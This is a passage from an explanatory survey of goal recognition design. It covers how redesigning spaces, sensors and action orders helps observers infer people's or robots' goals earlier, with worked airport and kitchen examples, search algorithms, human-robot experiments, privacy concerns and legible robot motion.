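Suppose that a traveller moves as intended only 80% of the time and otherwise ends up in another neighbouring cell. Even with the barrier in place, a step to the right then no longer proves that someone is going to the international gates. If 10% of domestic travellers drift right on their first step, and the domestic and international gates are equally popular, the probability that a traveller who moves right is going to the international gates is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or 89%.

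When actions can have random outcomes, the number of steps before the goal becomes clear depends partly on luck, so researchers replaced it with the largest expected cost an actor can incur before revealing the goal. *New metrics and algorithms for stochastic goal recognition design problems* (Wayllace, Hou and Yeoh, 2017) found that the first formal definition of this quantity didn't match what it was supposed to measure.

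Detours weaken the design more. Even with the barrier in place, the domestic traveller can take four extra steps to visit the international gates first, which hides the goal for six steps. If travellers can use the four extra steps however they like, their paths can overlap for even longer. Two travellers could wander around the hall together, reach the middle of the far wall after eight steps and still be two steps from either gate.

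If a traveller can take two extra steps, the single barrier no longer works, because they can go around it and return to the middle, which gives a WCD of 6. Keren and colleagues report that three barriers bring the WCD back to 0. This can only be right if nobody steps one way and immediately turns back, since two extra steps are enough to do that. A designer who wants to allow for hesitation therefore has to accept a WCD above 0 or make some movements one-way.

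An observer that misses some actions may also have to wait longer. Suppose two cells just to the right of the middle column have no sensors, one at the entrance and one at the far wall. In the open hall, an international traveller can walk up four steps and then take one step right unseen, so the WCD rises from 4 to 5. With the barrier in place, the WCD is 1, because the first step to the right goes unseen. Adding a sensor beside the entrance brings it back to 0.

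WCD also gives a goal that almost nobody pursues the same weight as a popular one. Wayllace and colleagues introduced expected-case distinctiveness (ECD), which weights goals by how likely they are. For example, 95% of travellers might be going to a domestic gate and can share only one step with anyone else. The remaining 5% are going to two neighbouring international gates and can share six steps with each other. The WCD is 6, but a simple weighted average is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 6 = 1.25.

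The best barrier can depend on which of the two scores is used. A barrier that separates the international travellers after one step cuts the WCD from 6 to 1 but the weighted average only from 1.25 to 1. A barrier that reveals the domestic travellers at once leaves the WCD at 6 but cuts the average to 0.3. An airport looking for a rare threat would probably prefer the first barrier, while a robot meant to help as many people as possible would do better with the second.

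### What a designer can change

Blocking an action is the simplest change, but it isn't always possible, because people may need that action to reach their goal. A less restrictive change is to require some actions to come before others. In the airport, the designer could require international travellers to collect a key from the bottom right corner. They would then have to start by going right, which no domestic traveller on a shortest route does. The WCD would fall to 0, and the trip would still take six steps. In a kitchen, storing the flour behind the griddle would make anyone who wants pancakes move the griddle first.

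A badly chosen order can make goals show later. If travellers to both gates had to pass through the cell to the right of the entrance, domestic travellers would walk further and everyone would share more of the route.

The designer can add a sensor where there was none, or improve one that confuses two actions, without changing people's behaviour. This can never raise the WCD, but it can't lower it below the value for an observer that sees everything. In the open airport hall, the WCD would still be 4 with perfect cameras.

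Keren and colleagues combine a sensor with a forced order of actions in an example where a robot rearranges blocks into one of two patterns. The observer can hear the gripper working but can't tell what it is doing, so it can only count actions, and the WCD is 3. A sensor that registers when the robot lifts a particular block reduces this to 1. If the designer also restricts the gripper so that it can open wider but never close again, the robot has to lift the blocks in order of width, and its first action reveals the pattern.

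The designer can also give actors information they lack. In work from 2020 that the survey describes, the observer knows the environment perfectly while the actors know only part of it, and the observer chooses which facts to reveal to make the actors' behaviour easier to interpret. Travellers who don't know where their gate is may keep to the middle of the hall until they see it, and a sign at the entrance would let them turn towards it straight away. *Pragmatic Reasoning in Design* (2026) offers a related theory, in which a designer arranges an object so that its user can work out hidden facts about how it functions. That designer already knows the user's goal, so the theory is about communication rather than goal recognition.

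Keren and colleagues compared blocking, ordering and sensors on simulated problems, each with two possible goals and at most four changes allowed. Actors always followed an optimal plan, and no change could make the best plan for either goal worse. The table shows how often worst-case distinctiveness (WCD) fell. The last column covers versions in which the observer missed some actions.

| Type of problem | Blocking actions | Forcing an order | Both | Adding sensors |
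|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving through a grid | 67% | 71% | 82% | 84% |
| Stacking blocks | 40% | 40% | 61% | 76% |
| Moving around a campus | 22% | 23% | 50% | 79% |
| Detecting intruders | 0% | 0% | 0% | 71% |
| Maintaining a space station | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17% |

Redesign usually helps less than the airport example suggests. The grid problems had an average WCD of about 10, and blocking and ordering together lowered it by only 1.3 on average. In the intruder and space station problems, no blocking or reordering available to the designer helped. Sensors helped more often, but partly by restoring information that the observer had been missing. No people took part, so the results don't show how someone would react to a rearranged workspace.

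### Searching for the best design

The most direct way to find the best design is an exhaustive search, which calculates the WCD with no changes, then with each single change, then with each pair, and so on. It stops when it reaches a WCD of 0 or runs out of permitted combinations. Because it tries smaller sets first, the design it finds achieves the lowest WCD with the fewest changes.

The search would finish quickly in the airport hall, where one barrier is enough to bring the WCD to 0. But the hall has 80 possible moves between neighbouring cells, counting each direction separately, so there are about 1.7 million ways to block up to four of them. If none of these brought the WCD to 0 and each check took 0.4 seconds, the search would take more than a week.

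Keren and colleagues shorten the search by looking at the two plans that produce the current WCD. In the open hall, both plans might start with four steps up, after which one goes two steps left and the other two steps right. Blocking a move that is in neither plan leaves both plans possible, so the WCD can't fall. The search therefore only has to consider the eight moves in these plans instead of all 80. Blocking the first step up gives a WCD of 0, blocking the second gives 1, and blocking the fourth gives 3. After each removal, the search finds the new worst pair of plans and repeats the process.

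The search can also abandon any set of removals that makes a goal take more effort to reach, since removing further actions won't reduce that effort. Both shortcuts work because removing an action never adds new plans. Keren and colleagues proved that the shortcut based on the worst pair still finds an optimal design when the changes include requiring actions to happen in a set order and improving sensors, as long as the limits on effort remain in place. The proof doesn't cover changes such as opening a new door, which could create routes that travellers to both gates share.

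In the 2014 tests, which allowed 30 minutes per problem, the exhaustive search finished 9% of the grid navigation problems and the pruned search finished 95%. In block-stacking, they finished 11% and 63%.

Pruning reduces the number of sets of changes to check, but that number still grows quickly as the designer is allowed more changes. If each worst pair of plans contains 30 different actions and the designer can make six changes, there may still be about a million sets. Each set also takes longer to check when people have more ways to reach their goals. *Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents using Machine Learning* (2024) therefore uses a trained model to predict WCD instead of calculating it for every design.

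### Keeping goals private

The same tools can also hide goals. A traveller who wants privacy in the open hall can work out which route keeps the goal ambiguous for longest, and take it by walking straight up the middle. A designer who wants to protect every traveller has to do more, because those who turn early reveal their goals even if they don't mean to.

Pozanco, Pereira and Borrajo (2024), in *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign*, measure this with worst-case non-distinctiveness, the number of steps everyone can take before anyone could reveal a goal. It is 0 in the open hall because someone might turn at once. Blocking four moves, such as the last step up to the far wall in every column except the middle one, raises it to 4. Anyone taking a shortest route then has to walk straight up through that opening, and observers learn nothing about the goal until the fifth step.

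Maximising WCD would not achieve this. The open hall already has the highest possible WCD for travellers on shortest routes, so a designer with that aim would leave the hall unchanged.

Pozanco and colleagues built a general search program that accepts either objective. It can also optimise scores unrelated to recognition, such as how close passengers pass to the shops or how far evacuees stay from danger. The program first lists the optimal plans for every goal. To test a barrier, it deletes the plans that the barrier blocks and compares the beginnings of those that remain, which is much faster than solving new planning problems for every design. On the grid problems that both methods could improve, it took 8 seconds on average, compared with 345 seconds for the 2014 method. It also cut the average WCD from 4.2 to 1.8, while the older method reduced it to 2.2.

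The program is this fast only when the list of plans is manageable. The researchers limited the list to 1,000 plans, so in problems with more, the program could miss a shared beginning and report a WCD that is too low. In some grid problems, making the list took the entire 15 minutes. The program improved about 16% of the problems when the aim was to reveal or hide goals or plans, though some of the others may have had no better design. It requires only that every goal stays reachable, whereas the 2014 rules didn't allow the lowest-cost plans to increase in cost. A designer who uses the program for a real building would have to add that limit.

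### Changing the setting during the task

A barrier built in advance has to suit everyone who passes, but an observer on the scene can respond to one person. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition*, from 2025, models an observer that chooses actions to learn more about an actor it can only partly see. It builds on work including a 2021 study by Gall, Ruml and Keren, in which the observer changes the environment during the task to make the actor reveal the goal sooner. A robot in the airport hall could leave the middle open for most travellers and block it only when someone's destination matters and is still unclear.

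*Active Inference via Incentive Design* (2025) changes what people gain from their choices. A leader who sees only part of a follower's behaviour sets incentives that make different types of follower act differently, and infers the type from what the follower does. In the airport, a moving walkway along the left wall would attract domestic travellers and be of little use to anyone else. Unlike a barrier, it would leave every route open, but a domestic traveller who preferred to walk could still go up the middle for four steps without revealing their goal.

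## Does rearranging a workspace help when real people use it?

Researchers have tested redesigned layouts with people in online grid games, in a cooking game and at a table shared with a robot arm. In all three, a program could generally infer people's goals earlier than with ordinary layouts. The published results don't show whether people and robots then worked faster or more safely together.

### Predicting WCD with a neural network

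Kasumba, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents*, replace the slow calculation of worst-case distinctiveness (WCD) with a neural network's prediction. (The paper is an earlier version of *Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents using Machine Learning*.) They generated 150,000 random grids, calculated the WCD of each and trained the network on most of the results. On grids of 13 by 13 cells, its predictions were typically off by about 0.4 steps.

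The search makes one change at a time. A single calculation with the network estimates how much blocking or unblocking each cell would lower the WCD. The program makes the most promising change that is possible, then repeats the calculation. To keep the number of changes down, it minimises

$$\text{predicted WCD} + \lambda \times \text{number of changes}$$

With λ = 0.5, for example, a change has to lower the predicted WCD by more than half a step to be worth making.

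Kasumba and colleagues also calculate WCD differently from Keren and colleagues. They take the one path that a model of the person predicts for each goal, and count the steps that these paths share from the start. The model can describe someone who doesn't take the shortest route. But a WCD of 0 no longer guarantees that the first move reveals the goal, because a real person may not follow the predicted path.

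On simulated six-by-six grids, the new search lowered the WCD about as much as exhaustive search. With up to 19 changes allowed, it took 0.2 seconds per grid, while exhaustive search took about 2 seconds. On 13-by-13 grids, neither exhaustive search nor the pruned search from 2014 could finish a single grid within an hour. The new search lowered the WCD on these larger grids more than a greedy search, which always makes the change with the largest immediate benefit. The new search's times don't include preparing the training data.

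### How online workers moved

To find out how people really move, Kasumba and colleagues recruited 200 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker played 15 games on six-by-six grids, moving from a start to a goal around blocked cells. The researchers trained a second network on about 70,000 moves by 160 workers and tested it on 20 others. It predicted 84% of their moves, compared with 71% for a model in which people take the shortest path.

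The 29% figure doesn't measure wasted moves, because a model that picks one shortest route will often be wrong about a person who takes another equally short one. Someone who has to go five cells right and two up in an open grid, for example, has 21 shortest routes. Some of the learned model's advantage may come from predicting which of these routes people prefer. Those predictions are still useful to a designer, because two goals are easier to tell apart if people's usual routes to them differ.

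For the second study, the researchers prepared four versions of 30 new grids. They left one version unchanged and redesigned another with greedy search. They produced the remaining two with the new search, once assuming shortest paths and once using the learned model. Each of 200 workers played all 30 grids in one version, with a randomly chosen goal in each. (The paper's appendix gives 200 workers in total, so it isn't clear whether the two studies had separate participants.)

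The researchers paired workers who had different goals in the same grid and counted the actions they had in common. In both versions from the new search, at least a quarter of the pairs had none. Overlap was generally lowest in the version based on the learned model. A Bayesian program given only the first part of each worker's path also inferred the worker's goal more accurately in the grids from the new search.

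The redesigns could be drastic, however, because the search was allowed up to 20 changes to a grid of only 36 cells. Few kitchens or warehouses could be altered that much. The program that inferred the goals used the same learned model that had guided the redesign, so a robot with a different model of people might gain less.

The task was simple too. Workers saw only their own goal, and the other goal appeared as a blocked cell, so they had no reason to hesitate between the two or change their minds. They also had no robot to react to.

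### Scoring and searching for layouts

Tung, Luebbers and colleagues (2024), in *Workspace Optimization Techniques to Improve Prediction of Human Motion During Human-Robot Collaboration*, don't use WCD. They score a layout by how clearly the robot could tell the person's goal from part of a movement, using the exponential rule for partial paths. If the true goal has the highest probability, the score is its lead over the runner-up. If another goal is ahead, the score is a penalty that grows with the distance the person has already covered:

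$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} P(\text{true goal}) - P(\text{runner-up}) & \text{if the true goal leads} \\ -c \times \text{length of path so far} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a person is reaching for a blue cube, and the robot gives blue a probability of 0.6 and red 0.3. The score is the difference, 0.3. Moving the red cube to the other side of the table might change the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.05, which raises the score to 0.85. If the robot gives red the higher probability instead, and *c* is 0.1, the score is −0.3 after three steps and −0.9 after nine.

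The program adds up these scores for every goal the person could have at each stage, over every permitted order of the task. Someone setting a table may have to put down the plate first and then either the fork or the spoon. The layout then has to make the path to the fork look different from the path to the spoon, but the path to the plate can look like either one.

There are too many layouts to check them all, so Tung and colleagues use a search method called MAP-Elites. It sorts layouts by features the designer chooses, such as the number of barriers and the order of the workstations, and keeps the best layout found for each combination. In the cooking game, the search began with 1,000 random kitchens. It then repeatedly picked a stored kitchen, tried moving or swapping stations and adding or removing barriers, and kept any change that raised the score.

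Keeping many different layouts helps the search avoid dead ends. For example, a kitchen with two barriers may score worse than the best kitchen with none. A search that kept only the top-scoring layout would discard it, even if moving one more station would have made it the best of all. Keeping many layouts also gives the designer a choice of good ones, including some with few barriers.

Some of the barriers at the table were virtual. Participants wore a HoloLens 2, a headset that adds computer images to the wearer's view, and saw cyan walls with red edges between the cubes. The walls marked areas participants were not supposed to enter, but a hand could pass through them. Each wall was 30 centimetres long and 1 centimetre thick, which was enough to make people reach for neighbouring cubes along different paths.

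### Results from the cooking game and the table

Twenty online participants played the cooking game alone. After a practice round, each made three soups in each of four kitchens. One kitchen was the middle-ranked of 1,000 random layouts. The search produced the other three, one to minimise walking, one to maximise the legibility score and one to do both.

A program learned the players' movement costs from recorded games and inferred which ingredient or dish station each player was walking to. At nearly every point of a trip, it was either significantly more accurate in the most legible kitchen than in the other three, or about as accurate there as in the best of them.

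The exception came when the program had seen 30% of the path. Tung and colleagues explain that the search penalised a wrong guess more after a long path than after a short one, so it allowed some early mistakes in exchange for fewer late ones. This may be a poor trade for a robot that has to choose its own ingredient early. *Improving Human Legibility in Collaborative Robot Tasks through Augmented Reality* (2023), a workshop paper the same four researchers wrote a year earlier, had proposed a fixed penalty for every wrong guess, which wouldn't favour late accuracy in this way.

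In the table experiment, 12 people aged 19 to 31 built two columns of cubes with a robot arm. The person reached for a cube first, and once the robot was confident which cube that was, it went for a different one. The experiment compared a layout with cubes sorted by colour and shape with three redesigned layouts: one with rearranged cubes, one with virtual barriers, and one with both. Each person made eight recorded reaches at each layout, for a total of 96 per layout.

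The robot's prediction program learned the average hand position, and how much it varied, at each stage of a reach for each cube. Before the program had seen half of a reach, it was significantly more accurate at the table with both changes than at the others, but the differences were smaller later in the reach. It also needed fewer examples with both changes, and reached about 90% accuracy with half of the available training data.

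This is because, when people reach for the same cube in similar ways, the program needs fewer examples to learn what a typical reach looks like. The virtual barriers made people's movements more alike than rearranging the cubes did. Compared with the sorted table, the total variance of hand positions was 17% lower with rearranged cubes, 45% lower with virtual barriers and 61% lower with both.

The program may be less accurate for a new worker than it was in testing. Tung and colleagues kept the mix of goals equal when they divided the reaches into training and test data, but they don't say that they kept each person's reaches together, so the program may have been tested on people whose other reaches it had learned from. Kasumba and colleagues avoided this in their first study by testing the network on workers whose moves weren't in its training data.

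### Making the robot do what people expect

Redesigning a space can also help people anticipate what a robot will do. *Designing Environments Conducive to Interpretable Robot Behavior* (Kulkarni, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2020) describes a restaurant where a robot carries food from the kitchen to two booths. Customers expect it to pass between two tables, but it can't, so it goes around them. The robot is already taking its best route, and no change in its behaviour could satisfy the customers. Putting two barriers across the gap would change what they expect without changing the robot's route.

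Kulkarni and colleagues call behaviour explicable if it matches what the person expects. They measure the mismatch by comparing the cost of the robot's plan with the cost of the plan the person had in mind:

$$\text{mismatch} = e^{\,|\text{cost of robot's plan} - \text{cost of expected plan}|}$$

A plan of the expected length scores 1, one two steps longer scores about 7, and one four steps longer scores about 55. If the person thinks the plan is impossible, the score is infinite. The formula compares only the lengths of plans, so a robot that takes an unexpected route of the expected length also scores 1, even though customers might be surprised to see it there.

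The design program weighs the mismatch against the cost of the changes and the robot's own effort. If it ignored the robot's effort, the best design would be to keep the robot in a cage, because it could then never surprise anyone. The program also counts each repetition of odd behaviour at 90% of the one before, on the assumption that people get used to it.

Suppose the restaurant robot's route is four steps longer than customers expect, and each barrier costs 30. Two barriers cost 60 and reduce the mismatch by about 54, so they aren't worth building for a single visit. Over ten visits, the reduction adds up to about 350, which makes them worth building. In the researchers' version of the example, the program also chose no barriers for one visit and both barriers for up to ten.

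The best choice can change again over a longer period if the redesign gives the robot more work. In a simulated delivery task, the person believed that a truck could be loaded and unloaded wherever its driver was. The redesign introduced a rule that the driver must get out first. This rule added steps to deliveries, and someone might have to explain it to the person. Every delivery needs the extra steps, but the person's surprise fades with repetition, and its total weight can never exceed ten times that of the first surprise. When planning for 50 repetitions, the program made no changes.

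In tests on three sets of simulated problems, planned over ten repetitions, redesign lowered the average mismatch by 85% in block-stacking, 59% in grid navigation and 39% in deliveries. The robot's plans became 10% longer in block-stacking and 15% longer in deliveries. They did not get longer in grid navigation, where the changes affected only what the person expected. The grid average is unreliable because the exponential formula lets a few very large mismatches dominate it.

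No people took part. The researchers gave the program a description of what people expected and assumed that people would understand each change. In a real building, some of the changes might just be notices explaining what the robot can't do, and people may not read them.

### Making the result match the request

Sometimes the state a robot leaves things in matters more than how it carries out a task. Sikes, Keren and Sreedharan (2024), in *Reducing Human-Robot Goal State Divergence with Environment Design*, imagine a person who asks a robot to water plants under heat lamps. The person expects it to use a watering can and doesn't know that it can use a hose. The robot sprays the plants, which fulfils the request, but the water also shatters the hot lamps, and sparks start a fire.

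Goal state divergence is the set of facts that are true in either the state the person expected or the state the robot produced, but not in both. If the person expected wet plants and an empty can, and the robot produced wet plants, a wet floor and broken lamps, the divergence is the empty can, the wet floor and the broken lamps.

The designer usually can't know which plan the person has in mind, so Sikes and colleagues calculate two bounds on how far the result could differ from what the person expects. They compare the result of every plan the person might think possible with the result of every plan the robot could carry out. The upper bound is the largest difference they find, and the lower bound is the smallest. If the upper bound is zero, the result must match what the person expected, provided the designer has described the person's beliefs and the robot's abilities correctly. If the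 lower bound is above zero, some mismatch is unavoidable.

An ordinary planner can calculate both bounds. It plans first with the actions the person believes the robot can take, then with those it can actually take, and compares the two results fact by fact. A very high penalty for each fact on which the results agree pushes the planner towards the largest divergence, while penalising each disagreement in the same way pushes it towards the smallest.

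The upper bound can be too pessimistic. Moving the hose to the far end of the greenhouse would make the robot less likely to use it, but the bound would stay the same because the robot still could. The designer would have to remove the hose to lower the bound, even though moving it might have been enough in practice.

To find the fewest changes that would prevent a mismatch, the program uses the planner to find changes that bring the lower bound to zero, then checks the upper bound. Sikes and colleagues used five sets of simulated problems to compare this method with testing every possible combination of changes. Their method was about four to five times as fast on four of the sets and 1.5 times as fast on the fifth. On one set of warehouse problems, it typically took 85 seconds, while testing every combination took 446. The researchers had built every problem so that five changes would solve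 it, so the results can't show how often a redesign would fix a real misunderstanding. This study had no human participants either.

### Using redesigned layouts at work

The experiments did not test much of what an employer would need to know. Their participants were online workers and a dozen young adults from a university campus, who played games or moved cubes for a short time. A factory worker who repeats a task for months may find routes around a barrier or learn to move in ways that make their goal clear without it. Tung and colleagues leave open whether people would still need the virtual barriers after some practice.

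Rearranging a workspace may also make people walk farther. Kasumba and colleagues limit the number of changes but not the walking distance. In the cooking game, the kitchen designed purely for legibility gave the most accurate predictions overall, but Tung and colleagues report only accuracy, so it is unclear how many extra steps it required. An extra two seconds per trip could outweigh the benefit of a robot that starts moving one second earlier.

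Redesign may also make the work more tiring. Cubes sorted by colour are easy to find, but a layout that scatters them to help the robot may make the person search. Tung and colleagues planned in 2023 to ask participants how smooth and safe the collaboration felt, and to test moving barriers in a warehouse, but they report neither in their 2024 experiments. They leave the study of how much mental effort complex layouts require to future work.

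Virtual barriers can block the wearer's view of things they need to see. *ARTOO-DARTU* (Fronk, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a HoloLens 2 system designed to reduce this problem when the headset displays information about a mobile robot, and a mock warehouse task built to study it. Images attached to a robot are especially awkward because they move with it. A fixed barrier is easier to get used to, but it could still hide a tool or another person's hand.

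Fixed barriers may also stop being useful partway through a task. In the experiments, the program chose the layouts before anyone started, so a barrier that separates two cubes at the beginning may stay in the way after both are gone. A headset could redraw the barriers after every step, but the worker would then have to keep learning new paths.

Tung, Gupta and colleagues (2026) continue work on the method in *Environment Design for Reliable Shared Autonomy with Probabilistic Guarantees*. They arrange objects so that a robot can tell more reliably which one a person is steering it towards, and derive a guarantee of how likely the robot is to be right if errors in the person's commands stay within a set limit. The optimised layouts did better in simulated tabletop tasks, and the researchers demonstrated the inference method on a real robot. Preprints from 2025 and 2026 appear to include no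 independent replications with people and no workplace trials.

A layout that makes people's goals clearer to a robot also makes them clearer to anyone else who has the recordings. Kasumba and colleagues acknowledge that goal recognition and accurate models of behaviour could be misused for surveillance, though they say their own work doesn't directly enable this. In a warehouse, barriers that reveal which bin a worker is heading for could also let the employer record workers' hesitations and changes of mind. People can still choose their goals, as Tung and colleagues noted of their own method in 2024, but they have fewer ways to keep them private.

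An employer could limit the risk by deleting each inferred goal as soon as the worker reaches the bin, when the robot no longer needs it. Deleting the movement data as well would protect workers more, but that data is needed to learn a model of how they move, and layouts based on a learned model had the least overlap in the grid games.

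## How can a robot make its own goal clear to people?

When a robot arm reaches for one of several cups in a shared workspace, the robot is the actor and the person beside it is the observer. If the person can tell early which cup the arm is heading for, they can leave that cup alone or start fetching what goes with it. The robot can help by taking a path that makes sense only for that cup, even if the path is a little longer.

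### Predictable and legible motion

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguished predictable motion from legible motion. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, compare this to handwriting. People write a diary in their quick everyday handwriting, but take more care over a note that someone else has to read. A friend who opened the diary would expect the quick handwriting but might struggle to read it.

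If two cups stand far apart, reaching directly for one of them is both predictable and legible. If they stand close together, a direct reach is still predictable, but it isn't legible because the first part of the movement could be aimed at either cup.

Dragan and Srinivasa assume that observers expect a robot to take the lowest-cost path, which makes that path the most predictable one. To measure legibility, they take the goal probability from a partial path and average it over the movement, giving early moments more weight:

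$$\text{legibility} = \frac{\int_0^T P(\text{true goal} \mid \text{path up to } t)\,(T-t)\,dt}{\int_0^T (T-t)\,dt}$$

*T* is the duration of the movement. The weight *T* − *t* shrinks to zero by the end, when the hand has almost arrived and its goal is obvious anyway.

Suppose a hand starts at (0, 0) and moves towards a target at (−3, 4). Another target is at (3, 4), and both are 5 units from the start. The cost is path length, β is 1 and the priors are equal. After moving two units straight towards the left target, the hand is 3 units from it and 4.84 units from the right target. This path is no detour for the left target but a detour of 1.84 units for the right, so an observer gives the left target a probability of 0.86.

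If the hand instead moves two units sideways to (−2, 0), it is 4.12 units from the left target and 6.40 from the right. Both detours have grown, to 1.12 and 3.40, but so has the difference between them, and the probability of the left target is now 0.91. The whole path to the left target grows from 5 units to about 6.1.

The table shows both paths through to the end, assuming they take the same time. Averaging the four probabilities with these weights gives a legibility score of 0.70 for the straight path and 0.75 for the other.

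| Share of the time elapsed | Weight | Left target's probability, straight path | Left target's probability, sideways first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| One quarter | 0.75 | 74% | 86% |
| One half | 0.5 | 92% | 95% |
| Three quarters | 0.25 | 98% | 99% |

The hand has to move 22% faster to cover the longer path in the same time. If it moves at one unit per second on both paths, a person who waits until one cup has a probability of 86% can act after about 1.6 seconds instead of 2, but the hand arrives 1.1 seconds later. The longer path is worth the delay if the person has a long job that depends on which cup it is, but not if both of them are waiting for the cup. A gentler bend would delay the hand less but also signal the goal less clearly.

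Dragan and Srinivasa's planner starts with the direct path and repeatedly bends it to raise its legibility score. This exaggerates the movement away from the wrong target, as animators do, although nobody programmed the planner to exaggerate. It bends the path more when the targets are close together. For the middle one of three targets, the direct path is already the most legible, because bending it to either side would suggest a neighbouring target. Exaggeration can be risky when there is an obstacle. In one example, the planner moved the path closer to an obstacle than people would expect, to make clear which of two goals the robot was heading for.

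The score also doesn't limit how much the planner exaggerates the motion. In the example above, moving the hand 10 units sideways first would raise the left target's probability to 99.6%, but the path would be 18 units long. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limit how inefficient the path can be.

### How people read exaggerated movements

To test the distinction between the two properties, Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online. Their videos showed a direct reach and an exaggerated reach by three characters: a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB and a human whose head was out of the picture. Some participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. A wrong answer scored nothing, and a right answer scored more the earlier it came. The average score was 6.75 for exaggerated reaches and 5.73 for direct ones, while random guessing would have scored 2.5. The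 effect was statistically significant but small, and weaker for the human than for the other two characters.

Other participants imagined how the character would move to a known goal and then rated how well the video matched what they had imagined. The direct path matched better for the dot and the human, but not for HERB. The researchers then asked five more people how they expected HERB to move, and got five different answers. One person thought its large hand would knock over the other object unless it came from the side, and another expected it to move one joint at a time. If people's expectations differ, a robot can't match them all with a single path.

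In a second experiment, 297 people each watched the dot follow one of seven paths, from a direct one to an extreme detour. Legibility rose with the amount of exaggeration up to a middle setting and then levelled off. Even on the most exaggerated path, people recognised the goal sooner than on the direct one.

The cost-based model can explain this more easily than the idea that observers simply understand efficient movements best. The model compares how wasteful a path is for each goal, and a path that is wasteful for both can still be clearly less wasteful for one.

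The model is less accurate about responses partway through the movement. Most people who watched the extreme path either answered almost at once or waited until near the end. The researchers therefore showed 90 people only the first half of a path. Viewers were more confident and more often right with the middle setting than with the direct or the extreme path. They were also more inclined to think the dot on the extreme path was going to neither target.

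The cost-based observer can't conclude that the robot is malfunctioning, because it divides all its belief among the listed goals. Adding "the robot is malfunctioning" to the list would make that conclusion possible. Suppose the observer gives malfunction a starting probability of 1%, a direct movement to a target has a relative likelihood of 1, and a malfunctioning robot makes any particular movement with a relative likelihood of 0.001. The probability of malfunction is still far below 1% when the hand has gone two units sideways, but reaches about 90% after ten. These figures are invented, but they show why it makes sense to limit how much the robot exaggerates its movements.

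The videos were slow, lasting 28 seconds in the second experiment, so the results don't show how much time a person would gain beside a real robot arm.

### Whether legible motion speeds up shared work

In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues had 18 people prepare tea orders with a real robot. The robot fetched one of four coloured cups, and the person collected the ingredients for that colour. Each person prepared four orders with each of three kinds of motion: legible, predictable, and "functional", which only had to reach the cup without hitting anything.

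The main test was the third order, when two cups stood close together and the person didn't know which one the robot would take. People worked out which cup it was in 33% less time with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 people were faster. There was no difference on the first order, where the cups were far apart.

The time until the last ingredient was on the tray did not differ significantly between legible and predictable motion. In the videos, some people who had guessed the cup early paused their work to look back at the robot and check. The robot also took longer than the people to do its part, so people could not have finished the order sooner by starting earlier. Legible motion may save more time when the person's part takes longer, but this experiment did not test that.

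Functional motion was clearly worse than both, and some participants thought the robot was searching or trying to trick them. But the comparison put functional motion at a disadvantage, because the researchers had generated several functional paths and picked the least legible one.

Twelve of the 18 preferred the legible motion. They also tended to rate it as more predictable, and some described the direct path as inefficient or thought it had started towards the wrong cup. In a follow-up, 16 people watched the videos without having to coordinate with the robot, and about 70% of the time they chose the predictable motion as the one they had expected. Dragan and colleagues conclude that people who find a movement helpful come to believe they expected it. If workers are asked whether a robot moves as expected, their answers may therefore depend more on how easy the robot is to work with than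 on what they expected.

### How people correct a legible robot

A person who supervises a robot needs to recognise its goal early enough to stop a mistake. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, tested whether legible motion helps. Sixty people each watched a robot arm place 64 coloured shapes into matching holes, and pushed the arm to a better place when they thought it was going wrong. Without correction, the arm would have got either 25% or 75% of the placements right. Its motion was legible, predictable or illegible, and in the illegible condition it headed for wrong holes first. Each of the six combinations of accuracy and motion had 10 participants.

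The researchers expected people to correct legible motion earlier and more accurately, but found no evidence of either. This may be because people waited so long to step in that even a direct path would usually have made the goal clear. When the less competent robot moved legibly, people stepped in with only about 4% of its path left, compared with 5% when it moved predictably. For the more competent robot, the figures were 16% and 14%.

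The robot's competence mattered more. People failed to correct 11% of the less competent robot's mistakes and interfered with 2% of its placements that would have succeeded. With the more competent robot, they failed to correct only 3% of mistakes but interfered with 10% of the placements that would have succeeded. Wang and colleagues suggest that people expect more of a robot that usually succeeds and step in at the first sign of trouble.

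People who put more physical effort into a correction tended to place the shape more precisely. Legibility affected only this link, which was weaker for legible motion than for predictable motion with the less competent robot. A robot that learned from these corrections and treated a hard push as a sign of precision would therefore be wrong more often when its motion was legible. Wang and colleagues suggest considering predictable motion for robots that make many mistakes. The evidence is limited because the analysis treated each correction as independent, even though many came from the same person.

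### Legible task plans

A robot can also make its goal clear through the order of its actions. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (Persiani and Hellström, 2026) extends legibility from arm movements to sequences of actions. For each goal, the robot calculates *R*, the efficiency ratio that Masters and Sardina use. *R* is the cost of the best plan divided by the cost of the best plan that includes the observed actions. The observer's likelihood for a goal is proportional to e^(R/τ), where τ sets how strongly inefficiency counts against a goal.

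Suppose a robot is making pancakes, but a person watching thinks it might be making an omelette. As in the earlier example, pancakes take eight steps, while an omelette takes six, or eight with an unnecessary trip for flour. If the robot heats the pan first, R is 1 for both dishes and each has a probability of 50%. If it fetches the flour first, R is still 1 for pancakes but falls to 0.75 for an omelette. With τ = 0.1, the probability of pancakes is then 92%. Pancakes take eight steps in either order, so the robot can make its goal clearer without taking extra steps.

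Reordering isn't always possible. If the pan had to be heated first, the robot could signal its goal early only by adding steps. In their tests, Persiani and Hellström found that more legible plans were generally less efficient, and that some kinds of task left less room for improvement than others. They had to add a term to the planner's objective to balance legibility and efficiency.

The robot also has to judge its plan by what the person believes it can do. In the greenhouse example, a person who doesn't know that the robot can use a hose won't infer from seeing it pick one up that it is about to water the plants. Persiani and Hellström therefore have the robot translate its plan into the person's understanding of the robot before calculating how legible the plan is.

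### Observers who see only part of a movement

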